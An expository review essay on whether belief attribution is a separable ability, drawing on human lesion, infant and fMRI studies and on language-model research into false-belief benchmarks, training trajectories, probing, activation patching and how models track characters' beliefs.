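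In 2006 the psychologist Valerie Stone and the philosopher Philip Gerrans argued that a dedicated mechanism is unnecessary. They say belief attribution needs only the simple social abilities that humans share with other animals, such as following another's gaze, together with good working memory, self-control and a general capacity to represent representations. If so, no injury could remove belief attribution alone, because every part of it has another use. Saxe accepts that nobody could pass a false-belief task without general abilities, since the subject has to follow the story, remember it and give an answer. She disagrees with Stone and Gerrans about whether something more is needed. A patient who lost only belief attribution would show that Stone and Gerrans were wrong, but the absence of such a patient is weaker evidence that they are right, because natural injuries are rarely that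 selective.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks children learn to read minds much as they learn to read print, from adults who talk to them about thoughts and feelings. She and Chris Frith made this comparison in 2014. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for humans to have evolved a brain area for it. Yet people who learn to read develop a patch of cortex that responds strongly to written words, and a stroke there can leave someone able to speak and write but not to read. A brain area dedicated to mind-reading might also develop through learning.

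Heyes's view would gain support if children in different cultures began to attribute beliefs at very different ages. Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble reported in 2013 that most of the Samoan children they tested didn't pass a false-belief task until they were about eight, and that around a third of those aged 10 to 13 still failed. However, people in some Pacific societies are reluctant to speculate about what others think, so some of these children may have been unwilling to answer rather than unable.

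The comparison with print also shows that dedicated machinery needn't be innate. On Heyes's account, people are born without a specialised region for beliefs but could develop one by adulthood, and could perhaps then lose it without losing much else. Finding such a region in adults would therefore not settle her dispute with Leslie.

### One system or two?

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems for tracking what others think. One is quick and takes little effort, but it tracks only "registrations", which are simple links between an agent, an object and a place. The other can handle any belief, but it develops later and uses attention and memory. People seem to deal with numbers in a similar way, using both a rough sense of quantity, which infants share with other animals, and arithmetic, which children have to learn.

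An injury could then destroy either system and spare the other. Someone who lost only the flexible system might still look towards the right box in the Sally-Anne test but give the wrong answer aloud. Someone who lost only the quick system might answer correctly when asked but fail to track beliefs unprompted, as the patients IM and KV often did.

The quick system should also have the limit that the repainted truck revealed, because a registration can't capture how something appears to a particular person. In 2013 Jason Low and Joseph Watts showed people a scene in which an onlooker could mistake one object, red on one side and blue on the other, for two. Adults could say what the onlooker would wrongly expect, but their eye movements didn't anticipate it. In *Do toddlers reason about other people's experiences of objects*, Woo, Chisholm and Spelke (2024) asked whether toddlers understand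 that two people can look at one object and experience it differently, as when one sees a 6 and the other a 9. They describe their findings as a limit to early reasoning about mental states. Both results are what Apperly and Butterfill would expect, although the first depends on anticipatory looking, which has proved an unreliable measure.

### Knowing your own mind

Someone who lost the ability to attribute beliefs to other people might also lose some knowledge of their own mind. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people have no direct access to their own judgements and decisions, and interpret themselves with the same faculty they use to interpret others. Their only advantage in interpreting themselves is that they can also draw on their own feelings, mental images and inner speech.

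Such a person would still *have* beliefs, and would look for her keys where she had left them, but she could no longer think "I believed the keys were in the drawer, and I was wrong."

Developmental evidence fits this quite well. In 1988 Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a sweet packet that turned out to contain pencils. Many three-year-olds said that another child would think it held pencils, and that they had thought so too before opening it. A 2001 meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues found that children did about as well on questions about their own past beliefs as on questions about other people's beliefs. Adults also misjudge the reasons for their own choices. When Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among identical pairs of stockings, they tended to pick the pair on the right, then said they chose it because it was better made.

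Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich hold instead that people have a separate mechanism for monitoring their own mental states, so someone could lose knowledge of her own mind but keep knowledge of other minds, or the reverse. A patient who could report her own beliefs but not attribute any to others would support their view. But a patient who had lost both abilities might appear to fit this description, because she could correctly answer whether she thinks the truck is on Juniper Lane just by considering where the truck is, without thinking about her beliefs. A fair test would have to ask about beliefs she has since given up.

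If Carruthers is right, the damage could affect even predictions that have nothing to do with other people. You have to think about your own beliefs to reason that you were tired when you read the map and so may have the wrong road, though not to change your mind when you see new evidence. A person who couldn't reason this way would predict physical events less well whenever the best prediction depended on distrusting her own earlier judgement.

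### What infants expect

If infants attribute beliefs before they can talk, it is harder to argue that they learned to do so from conversation or by revising a theory. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported evidence that 15-month-olds attribute beliefs. The infants watched an actor hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box, sometimes out of her sight. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, and these infants looked longer when the actor didn't reach for the box where she had last seen the toy, even if she reached for the one that now held it.

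Leslie and colleagues took this as a sign that the theory-of-mind mechanism was operating. *Psychological reasoning in infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016) reviews two decades of research on infants' reasoning about other people. Baillargeon thinks three-year-olds fail the spoken test because answering a direct question makes extra demands on them, not because they lack the concept of belief.

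The same looking times have simpler explanations. Perner and Ruffman suggested that infants might have learned that people search where they last saw things, and this kind of behaviour rule also complicates the ape experiments. In 2020 Kimberly Burnside and colleagues replaced the actor with a toy crane, which repeatedly moved towards the box that held an object. When the object changed places while the crane was away, 16-month-olds looked longer if the crane then turned to the new location. Either infants attribute beliefs to cranes, or the looking times don't depend on attributing beliefs. The second seems to me the more likely default reading for a machine with no face, but a mechanism that detects minds too readily could produce the first.

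Many laboratories have also failed to reproduce the infant findings. Most of the failures involve anticipatory looking, the method that Southgate and her colleagues used with two-year-olds, but some involve other tests that don't require speech. Anticipatory looking has failed with adults too. Adults can attribute false beliefs, so a test that doesn't detect the ability in them can't show that infants lack it.

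ManyBabies, a group of infant laboratories that run the same experiment and pool their data, approached the problem by first asking whether toddlers aged 18 to 27 months, and adults, look to different places depending on whether an agent knows where its target is. If they look to the same places in both cases, their gaze is unlikely to be a good measure of whether they understand false beliefs. Even if they look to different places, researchers will still have to show that toddlers understand false beliefs, because someone who doesn't know where a thing is needn't have a false belief about it.

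Some newer evidence for early understanding comes from which agents toddlers prefer, rather than where they expect an agent to go. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, showed toddlers a character who wanted a particular toy, and two agents who each opened a different box. If the agents had seen the toys change places, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box with the wanted toy inside. If the agents hadn't seen this, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where the toy used to be, even though the toy was no longer there. Toddlers seem to have judged the agents by what the agents were trying to do. Given how other infant findings have fared, other laboratories need to replicate this one before it can count as strong evidence.

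The infant evidence gives some support to an early mechanism for attributing beliefs, but much less than it seemed to in 2005. It bears on how people acquire this ability, and even a mechanism that worked from birth might share most of its parts with other abilities.

### Reading about beliefs in a scanner

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which rises where neurons have become more active. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) used it in *People thinking about thinking people* to look for brain regions that respond specifically to thoughts. In their first experiment, 25 adults read short stories. In one, a boy tears newspaper into strips for an art project and goes out to buy flour, and his mother throws the strips away. In a control story, someone leaves a pot of water on a low heat overnight, and by morning the water is gone. Both require the reader to infer something hidden, but only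 the first involves a false belief. In 22 of the 25 people, part of the temporo-parietal junction responded more to the belief stories.

The second experiment used false-photograph stories as the control. Seven people took part in both experiments. In the region the first experiment had identified in each of them, the signal averaged 1.6% above resting level for belief stories and 0.7% for photograph stories. Stories about people's desires also produced a stronger response than descriptions of people's appearance, which produced no stronger a response than descriptions of objects. The region therefore seems to respond to thoughts and desires rather than to any description of people.

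Researchers now use the contrast between belief and photograph stories as a "localizer", a short scan before the main experiment that finds the regions in each person's brain that respond to stories about beliefs. In *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, each participant read ten stories in each of four runs, about 22 minutes in total. The localizer doesn't measure how well someone understands beliefs, and *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* notes that nobody had validated the task for that purpose.

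The localizer depends on how well the photograph stories match the belief stories. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011), in *False belief vs. false photographs*, gave 15 adults the stories outside a scanner. They read the photograph stories more slowly than the belief stories, and they were least accurate when asked what the photograph showed. Those were the only questions that people with better working memory answered more accurately, with a correlation of 0.53. Other research had found that activity in the right temporo-parietal junction falls as people hold more in working memory, even when the task doesn't involve minds. The region might therefore be less active during photograph stories because they are harder to keep in mind.

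Saxe and Kanwisher had also found that people answered the photograph questions more slowly, but drew the opposite conclusion. They reasoned that if the region merely responded to difficulty, the harder photograph stories should have produced more activity. This assumes that difficulty increases activity, but Callejas and colleagues argue that it can reduce activity in this region.

Working memory probably doesn't explain everything, however. People took about as long to read the stories about hidden physical causes (6.5 seconds) as the belief stories (6.4 seconds), yet the region still responded more to the belief stories. It also responded more to people's wishes than to their height or clothes, and readers don't have to reconstruct an earlier scene to understand a description of someone's height. But similar reading times don't guarantee equal demands on memory, and Callejas and colleagues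 didn't scan anyone, so neither side has tested the explanation directly.

They suggest that belief stories are easier because people get so much practice thinking about minds. They cite a study of children aged 6 to 11. In the younger children, the right temporo-parietal junction responded equally to stories about thoughts and to control stories, but in the older ones it responded more to the stories about thoughts. If the region becomes selective during the school years, that fits Heyes's comparison with reading at least as well as it fits an innate mechanism.

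Other researchers have questioned whether the region deals only with minds. Mitchell, in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, reports that the region also responds when people redirect their attention in non-social tasks. Triantafyllou, Brown and colleagues, in *Distinct regions of right temporo-parietal junction are selective for theory of mind*, attribute the two responses to separate, neighbouring areas. In 2006 Perner and colleagues added false signs to the comparison. The left temporo-parietal junction responded to false signs as well as false beliefs, while the right responded mainly to beliefs. This suggests Perner could be right about the left side of the brain and Leslie about the right. It would also explain why the three patients with damage on the left had trouble with misleading photographs as well as beliefs.

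In *Fractionating theory of mind* (2014), Matthias Schurz and colleagues pooled imaging studies that used six kinds of task, including false-belief stories and judging feelings from photographs of eyes. All six activated the back part of the temporo-parietal junction on both sides and an area in the middle of the frontal lobes. Each kind of task also had its own pattern of activation around this shared core. The overlap is good evidence that thinking about minds reliably involves these regions. But judging a feeling from someone's eyes doesn't require working out a belief, so the overlap also counts against the view that the core handles only beliefs.

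Predicting how objects will move involves a different set of brain regions. In *Functional neuroanatomy of intuitive physical inference*, Fischer, Mikhael and colleagues (2016) showed 12 people videos of unstable towers of blocks and asked either where the blocks would land or whether more of them were blue or yellow. The same people then watched two dots that either bounced like billiard balls or moved as if they were interacting socially, and predicted one dot's path after it vanished. Five regions in the frontal and parietal lobes responded more to the physical version of both tasks. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* adds behavioural evidence. People who did well on one physics task tended to do well on others, and differences in spatial ability and working memory didn't account for this.

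These studies support the view that the brain uses partly separate machinery to model minds and objects. But the physics regions also responded to the social dots, which still couldn't pass through walls, so predicting where one dot would chase another seems to have involved some physics. About 45% of the physics regions also responded in two working-memory tasks. Fischer and colleagues compare the physics regions to a computer's graphics chip, which can run the physics of a video game but is also useful for computer vision and training neural networks.

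### Why selective activity doesn't show what a person could lose

Removing that graphics chip would disable much more than the game's physics. The same could be true of a brain region that responds strongly to beliefs, because a scan compares only the tasks the experimenters chose, and the region might be just as active in a task they never tried.

The region might also help process photograph stories. Its signal for them was less than half its signal for belief stories, but still above its resting level. Suppose that 60% of the region's active neurons process only beliefs and 40% process any outdated representation. Belief stories would activate all of them and photograph stories only 40%, so the region would look selective for beliefs. But destroying it would also destroy the neurons used for photograph stories.

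Comparing two tasks also hides whatever they have in common. If reasoning about beliefs and reasoning about photographs depend equally on a memory system, subtracting one scan from the other removes that system from the result, even though nobody could attribute beliefs without it. Conversely, a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it.

To find out whether a region is necessary, researchers have to interfere with it. Saxe (2018), in *Theory of mind neural basis*, says that imaging, studies of brain injury and studies of magnetic stimulation, which briefly disrupts a patch of cortex from outside the skull, all point to the same regions. In 2010 Liane Young and colleagues applied magnetic stimulation to the right temporo-parietal junction while people judged stories about harm. The stimulation made their judgements depend less on what the characters believed, so they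 found failed attempts to hurt someone more acceptable. This is good evidence that the region contributes to using beliefs in moral judgement. But the participants still took beliefs into account to some extent, and the experiment didn't test whether they had become worse at predicting anything else.

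## When do language models learn to track beliefs, and what comes first?

A few developers publish copies of a language model saved at many points during its training. Researchers can give every copy the same tests to see which abilities appear first, whereas they can't go back and test an adult's brain as it was before it could attribute beliefs. The order in which abilities appear bears on whether belief attribution is separable in learning.

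In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested saved copies from two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. These models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in text. The largest OLMo 2 model in the study has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on about five trillion tokens. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion.

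The test consists of 192 short passages (12 stories in 16 versions each) that Sean Trott and colleagues wrote in 2023. In one story, David puts some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he watches. The passage ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers check whether the model gives a higher probability to "garage" or "fridge". The versions also vary the order in which the story mentions the two places, so always choosing the place mentioned last doesn't improve a model's score.

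None of the Pythia models did better than chance, even the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with one billion parameters, didn't either, though it was trained on about four trillion tokens. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models improved, and only late in training. So a model seems to need both size and a lot of training text to learn to track beliefs.

### Facts before beliefs, with some odd gaps

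Rivière and colleagues also tested entity tracking, which means keeping track of where each object is as a text proceeds. They gave each of the 192 passages four new endings, about where the wine was at the start, where it was at the end, who put it in the garage and who moved it to the fridge. The 13-billion-parameter model generally improved on both location questions, and on naming Marta as the person who moved the wine, before it improved on beliefs. It also generally ended up more accurate on these three questions than on beliefs.

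The model did badly on the remaining question. Throughout training, it tended to answer that Marta had put the wine in the garage, although David had put it there. Rewording the questions so that they differed only in the location did not change this.

The model also made mistakes about what Marta believes. She moved the wine herself, so she always knows where it is, but the model favoured the garage when the last sentence began "Marta thinks". It also leaned towards the garage when David was the one who had missed the move, even though the question was about Marta.

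These mistakes suggest that the model wasn't tracking each character's beliefs separately. It could answer many of the questions about David correctly with a cruder rule, such as favouring the first location if anyone was absent for the move. That rule gives the wrong answer about Marta, as the model did. The model's correct answers about David are therefore weaker evidence of belief attribution than they seem.

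They also don't refute the claim that attributing beliefs depends on tracking facts. The model tracked David's false belief but couldn't identify who had put the wine in the garage. It did track where the wine had been and where it was now, which are the facts that David's belief is about.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) compares belief tracking with grammar during the training of OLMo 2. The model scored above 80% on a standard grammar test after 0.05% of its training text, but it took 12.5%, 250 times as much, to do better than chance on false beliefs. Its belief scores then went up and down, while its grammar scores stayed steady.

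### Why coming first doesn't mean being necessary

If belief attribution depends on tracking facts, models should learn to track facts first. They do, and since they could have learned to attribute beliefs first, this order is some evidence for the dependence.

But we would probably see the same order even if the later ability didn't depend on the earlier one, partly because the belief questions are harder. A model with a single ability that steadily improves will pass an easy test before a hard one, and if that ability steadily declines, the model will fail the hard test first.

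Another reason is that models learn something sooner if it helps them predict their training text more often. A model will probably learn the capital of France before the capital of Burkina Faso, because more people write about France, but it doesn't need the first fact to learn the second. Knowing grammar helps a model predict almost every sentence, and knowing where things are helps it predict most stories. Far fewer passages require it to recognize that someone is wrong. Like the agent that rarely has to predict mistaken people, the model would barely reduce its average error by learning to handle them. It might therefore learn this late even if the skill shared nothing with entity tracking.

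There is also very little data on the order itself. Rivière and colleagues tracked how one model answered the fact questions over the course of training, and they chose that model because its answers looked most like belief attribution. A different training run or mixture of text might produce a different order.

A better test would be to train two copies of a model on text that differs only in how often objects get moved, and see whether the copy that learns entity tracking later also learns to attribute beliefs later. If it did, that would be good evidence that learning to attribute beliefs depends on learning to track entities. It wouldn't show that a trained model still needs entity tracking to attribute beliefs.

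### The pull of "thinks"

The word "thinks" has a surprisingly large effect on these models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues published accuracy scores for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model only predicts text. Each question has two possible answers, so we can convert these scores into how often each model chose the first location (the garage in David's story). A perfect model would choose it 100% of the time when David missed the move and 0% when he saw it.

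| Parameters | Last sentence | David missed the move | David saw the move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | "goes to get" | 25% | 23% | 2 points |
| 1 billion | "thinks" | 29% | 25% | 4 points |
| 7 billion | "goes to get" | 4% | 0% | 4 points |
| 7 billion | "thinks" | 56% | 31% | 25 points |
| 13 billion | "goes to get" | 54% | 10% | 44 points |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 points |
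| 32 billion | "goes to get" | 83% | 25% | 58 points |
| 32 billion | "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 points |

The 13-billion-parameter model correctly chooses the garage in 94% of the false-belief passages that end with "thinks". But it also chooses the garage 81% of the time when David watched Marta move the wine, so its answer depends mostly on the word "thinks" and only slightly on what David saw. With "goes to get", it is right about false beliefs only 54% of the time, but what David saw affects its answer much more. For the 7-billion-parameter model, what David saw matters more with "thinks". The largest model may show a smaller difference with "thinks" only because it can hardly choose the garage more than 98% of the time.

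Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models learn to expect a mistake after "thinks" from how people use the word. Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" usually either doesn't know whether Bo went or knows that he didn't. If they knew he had gone, they would be more likely to say "Alex knows". In support of this, Kouwenhoven and colleagues shifted the 7-billion-parameter model's answers by adding or subtracting a pattern of internal activity associated with "thinks".

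Across the 17 models that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, later training to follow instructions reduced the effect somewhat, but later training to reason step by step made it stronger.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 open models with 613 people on the same 192 passages, with each person completing one passage. People were also more likely to name the first location after "thinks", and the size of this effect was close to the middle of the range for the models.

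What the character saw affected people much more than it affected any of the models. After correction for multiple tests, only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to it. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people, and the average across all models was 56.4%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, although a 13-billion-parameter model beat others more than twice its size.

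### What text alone can teach

Trott and colleagues conclude that patterns in text could fully explain the effect of the word "thinks" on people, but not how strongly people respond to what a character saw. The 14 models still show that a system can learn some sensitivity to what others know without eyes, a body, companions or a built-in mechanism for beliefs.

However, these models read vastly more language than anyone hears in a lifetime and still did worse than people. Language seems to help people too, since the deaf adults in Nicaragua understood false beliefs better as their language improved. But people's understanding must also come partly from something else, perhaps from watching and dealing with others or from innate abilities.

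Text is also an unusual source of evidence about the world because the people who write it can attribute beliefs. They mention that David didn't see the move when it will matter, and they choose between "thinks" and "knows" based on the facts. A model that learns from text is learning from people who have already worked out much of what others believe. Its success at tracking beliefs doesn't show that a learner with only a video of David's kitchen could do the same.

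The results show that a model can be fairly good at entity tracking while still poor at belief attribution. This doesn't establish that the two are separable in learning, because the models learned both from the same text by the same method. The small open models in these studies are far weaker than the best systems, so the gap might close as models improve.

### Are strong models good at the world and poor at minds?

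In 2024 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks for the study, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers.

By then Tomer Ullman had shown how fragile such results could be. In one standard task, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and models correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would believe the label, though she could see the popcorn.

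Melanie Sclar and colleagues took this approach further in 2025, using a program to generate stories designed to make models fail. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) lists an earlier version of that work among tests that rely on tracking things like where objects are. A model could fail such a test because it lost track of the objects, even if it would have handled the beliefs correctly.

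Lupu and colleagues avoided this problem with a word game. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". On each turn, Alice gets a three-digit code in which each digit refers to a keyword, and she gives a public hint for each digit. Bob and Eve both try to work out the code from the hints, but Eve doesn't know the keywords. "Zeus" might be a good hint for "thunder" once, but if Alice keeps giving hints about storms, Eve will notice the pattern. Alice therefore has to consider what Bob and Eve each know.

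The language models played worse than people and worse than simple programs that choose words by how similar their meanings are. Those programs do well without modelling anyone's mind because Alice and Bob share a method and a set of word associations from the start, but the programs can fail badly with an unfamiliar partner. So a good score in this game doesn't require theory of mind, although a good score with strangers would be harder to get without it.

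The researchers also used the game to recreate Gopnik and Astington's sweet-packet experiment with children. A model playing Eve guessed the keywords, and the researchers then told it the real ones. They asked what it had thought before, or what a second eavesdropper would think. The newer reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, did significantly worse at this than older models.

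Reasoning models have done better in more recent tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek's R1 made no mistakes on versions of the Sally-Anne test, even those that asked what one character thinks another believes. They also wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes. Every model failed the stories based on two of these changes, though GPT-5 got some partial credit. On the ten stories based on the other changes, Claude got full marks with its reasoning turned on and 70% with it turned off.

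One of the changes that made the models fail was very small. Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he should see the flower straight away, because it is on top of the suitcase and not inside. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the scene. If so, they lack knowledge of what a person in a room can see, which is arguably part of the world model. But Claude may just have recognised a familiar kind of story and given the usual answer.

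More reasoning doesn't always help a model tell true beliefs from false ones. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for OpenAI's o3-mini model. With brief reasoning, the model got 62.5% of false-belief questions and 65.5% of true-belief questions right. Longer reasoning raised its false-belief score to 99.5% but lowered its true-belief score to 28.5%, leaving the average at 64%. The extra reasoning seems to have made the model more likely to treat people as mistaken, but no better at telling when they are.

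### Saying what others know and acting on it

Most of these tests ask about beliefs directly, whereas an agent usually has to use beliefs to decide what to do. *EnactToM*, the benchmark in which several agents share a 3D house, tests both. On its hard tasks, seven models including GPT-5.4 correctly answered an average of 45% of questions about other agents' knowledge, but completed the tasks in only about 5% of attempts. No model completed any task in all three attempts.

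The designers kept a task only if agents could complete it when everyone had all the information, so the physical part was manageable and the difficulty lay in working with what each agent did and didn't know. In one failed attempt, the only agent that knew which cabinet to use told its partners after they had put the object on the wrong one. The designers examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to problems of this sort. This is the best evidence here that a strong model can understand its surroundings and still deal badly with other minds.

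It still isn't evidence of a clean separation, because agents with private information also know less about the house itself and have to plan around locked-off rooms and a limited number of messages. The designers also generated the hard tasks using examples that three models had mostly failed. Two of those models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3.2, were among the seven tested, which makes low scores more likely. On the standard tasks, the two Gemini models completed about 40% of their attempts but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions about knowledge.

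Other results suggest that strong models can do as well as people or better. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 scored 25 percentage points higher than people on false-belief tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 18 points lower. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played repeated games against a program that adapted to their choices. GPT-5 did about as well as people at a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. It did better than people at a version of rock-paper-scissors in which some opponents tried to anticipate the player's next move.

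Winning these games doesn't always depend on predicting the opponent, though. Sohail and colleagues asked some models to predict the employer's choice before making their own. DeepSeek's average payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1, yet its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini's payoff also rose, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Across the groups, players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so some models may have done better just by becoming harder to exploit.

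Models can also have trouble remembering what someone used to believe. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested six fairly small or old models on conversations in which a speaker changes their mind. In one, a customer expects to book a table for the same day, then learns that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The models were good at saying what the speaker believes now, but much worse at saying what the speaker believed earlier. The researchers compare this with the way new information interferes with people's memory of old information. The problem may therefore be a weakness in memory that affects outdated facts as much as outdated beliefs.

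Strong models are nearly perfect on the classic stories and can match people in some simple games, but they have trouble deciding who needs to know what. Stronger models have since appeared, so any of these failures may already be out of date.

### What do the tests measure?

Kosinski argued that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tests don't measure it in people. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think neither has to be true. They compare the false-belief task with the mirror test. In that test, an animal with a red dot on its forehead shows that it recognises itself by touching the dot when it sees its reflection. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't make it self-aware or make the test useless for animals.

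Hu and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about models largely because some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches them in the same way. A model could answer multiplication problems by looking them up in a list, with a new entry added each time someone found a mistake. Its score would keep rising without it ever multiplying. Developers could do the same with false-belief stories by training on each published failure, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models that don't change. Kouwenhoven and colleagues did this, and confirmed that the 192 passages weren't in OLMo 2's training text.

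Hu and colleagues accept that models can also fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. A model might not connect "transparent" with being able to see inside the bag. The wording can also mislead, because readers assume a writer mentions a label for a reason. People do worse too when the bag is transparent, but by much less than the models did.

De Haan and colleagues reply to Ullman that models already had most of the ability they needed, and that odd wording merely disrupted it. In their example, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes". With its reasoning turned off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label. When they asked why, it changed its answer and explained that Jake had put the toys in the box himself. This suggests that the knowledge was available, but the question may also have prompted the change by implying that the first answer was wrong. Their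 reply would be more convincing with an independent way to tell a disrupted ability from a missing one, because otherwise it could explain away any failure.

A model's answers are enough to measure how well it predicts people, provided that the tests are varied and include cases where a character's belief is true. To know whether someone could remove belief attribution without damaging anything else, we also need to know how the model produces those answers. A model that relies on the word "thinks" and one that records what each character has seen could get the same score, but damaging the same ability in both would affect them very differently.

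## How do language models keep a character's belief apart from the facts?

Researchers have studied the internals of several open models to see how they answer questions about a character's beliefs. The results bear mainly on architectural separability, because they show whether the parts of a model that handle beliefs also handle plain facts, photographs and other records.

### Reading and changing a model's internal activity

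A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers (48 in Qwen2.5-14B, which several of these studies used). Each layer adds to every list, partly through attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. By the upper layers, the list for the last token of a question can contain information from anywhere in the story. The model uses that list to predict the first word of its answer.

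A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one fact from these numbers, such as whether Alice saw the truck move. If the probe works on new stories, the information is present at that point in the model, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses particular information in its internal activity. Researchers run the model on two stories, copy the activity at a chosen layer and token from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model has read that Alice missed the move, and its answer changes from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane when researchers paste in activity from a run in which she watched it. The pasted activity must then carry something that affects the answer. In a related method called steering, researchers add a fixed pattern of activity, called a direction, instead of copying activity from one particular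 run.

### Reading out two points of view

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used probes to look for a character's point of view inside a small model, Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers followed each story with a statement about what was in the pitcher. They trained one probe on each attention head to detect whether the statement was true, and another to detect whether Noor believed it.

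Many attention heads in all but the earliest layers carried information about whether the statement was true. Most heads carried no useful information about Noor's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers identified it correctly more than 80% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues then steered Mistral towards the pattern for false statements that Noor believes. Its accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. Steering in random directions made almost no difference. As with o3-mini's longer reasoning, these changes could mean only that the model had become more likely to treat people as mistaken. But Mistral also got both versions of a story right more often (58%, up from 31%), so it did get better at telling the two cases apart. In DeepSeek-7B, the other model they steered, steering seems mainly to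 have changed the model's bias, since false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74% but the score for getting both versions right only rose from 37% to 38%.

Zhu and colleagues found this direction using questions about beliefs, but applying it also raised Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40% on questions about what a mistaken character would do next. This suggests that the model uses some of the same information to report a belief and to predict an action.

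*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues later found that representations of belief are more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. But neither probing nor steering explains how a model works out what Noor believes. Zhu and colleagues also didn't compare beliefs with photographs or signs, so the pattern they found for "believed but false" might appear for any statement that used to be true.

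### How a model finds Carla's coffee

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps a model takes between reading a story and answering a question about a character's belief. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

The model processes the story before it reaches the question. Prakash and colleagues found that it labels the information it stores so that it can retrieve it later, through a process they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a label, a bit like the two halves of a cloakroom ticket. One copy, the address, stays beside the stored information, and the other, the pointer, goes to a later token where that information will be used. Attention heads at the later token match the pointer to the address and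 retrieve the information.

The labels record the order in which things appear. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second. The model answers the question in two lookbacks:

1. In the binding lookback, the token "coffee" carries the address "second character, second object". The words "Carla" and "cup" in the question supply a matching pointer. The model doesn't yet retrieve the word "coffee", only the label "second drink".
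2. In the answer lookback, "second drink" serves as the new pointer. It matches the label on "coffee", and the model retrieves the word itself.

A patching experiment supports the idea that the model retrieves a label before the word. The researchers wrote another story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the right answer is the first drink. They copied the activity at the last token from a run on this story into the same place in the run on the original story. In Llama-3-70B, copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories they tested. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At that stage the copied activity must have represented "the first drink", which was beer in the original story.

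Prakash and colleagues also tested whether the address and the pointer come from the same label. They changed the labels on the characters and objects, which should change the address and the pointer together, so that they still match. The model still gave its original answer. When they held the model's activity at the drink words fixed, so that only the pointer could change, the model retrieved the other drink.

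Very little of this is specific to minds so far. Nobody in the story is mistaken, and a model could use the same steps to work out who put what in which container. But the instructions require the model to answer "unknown" if asked what Bob believes about Carla's cup, because he neither filled it nor saw her fill it. This tests whether the model can recognise ignorance, which is easier than representing a false belief.

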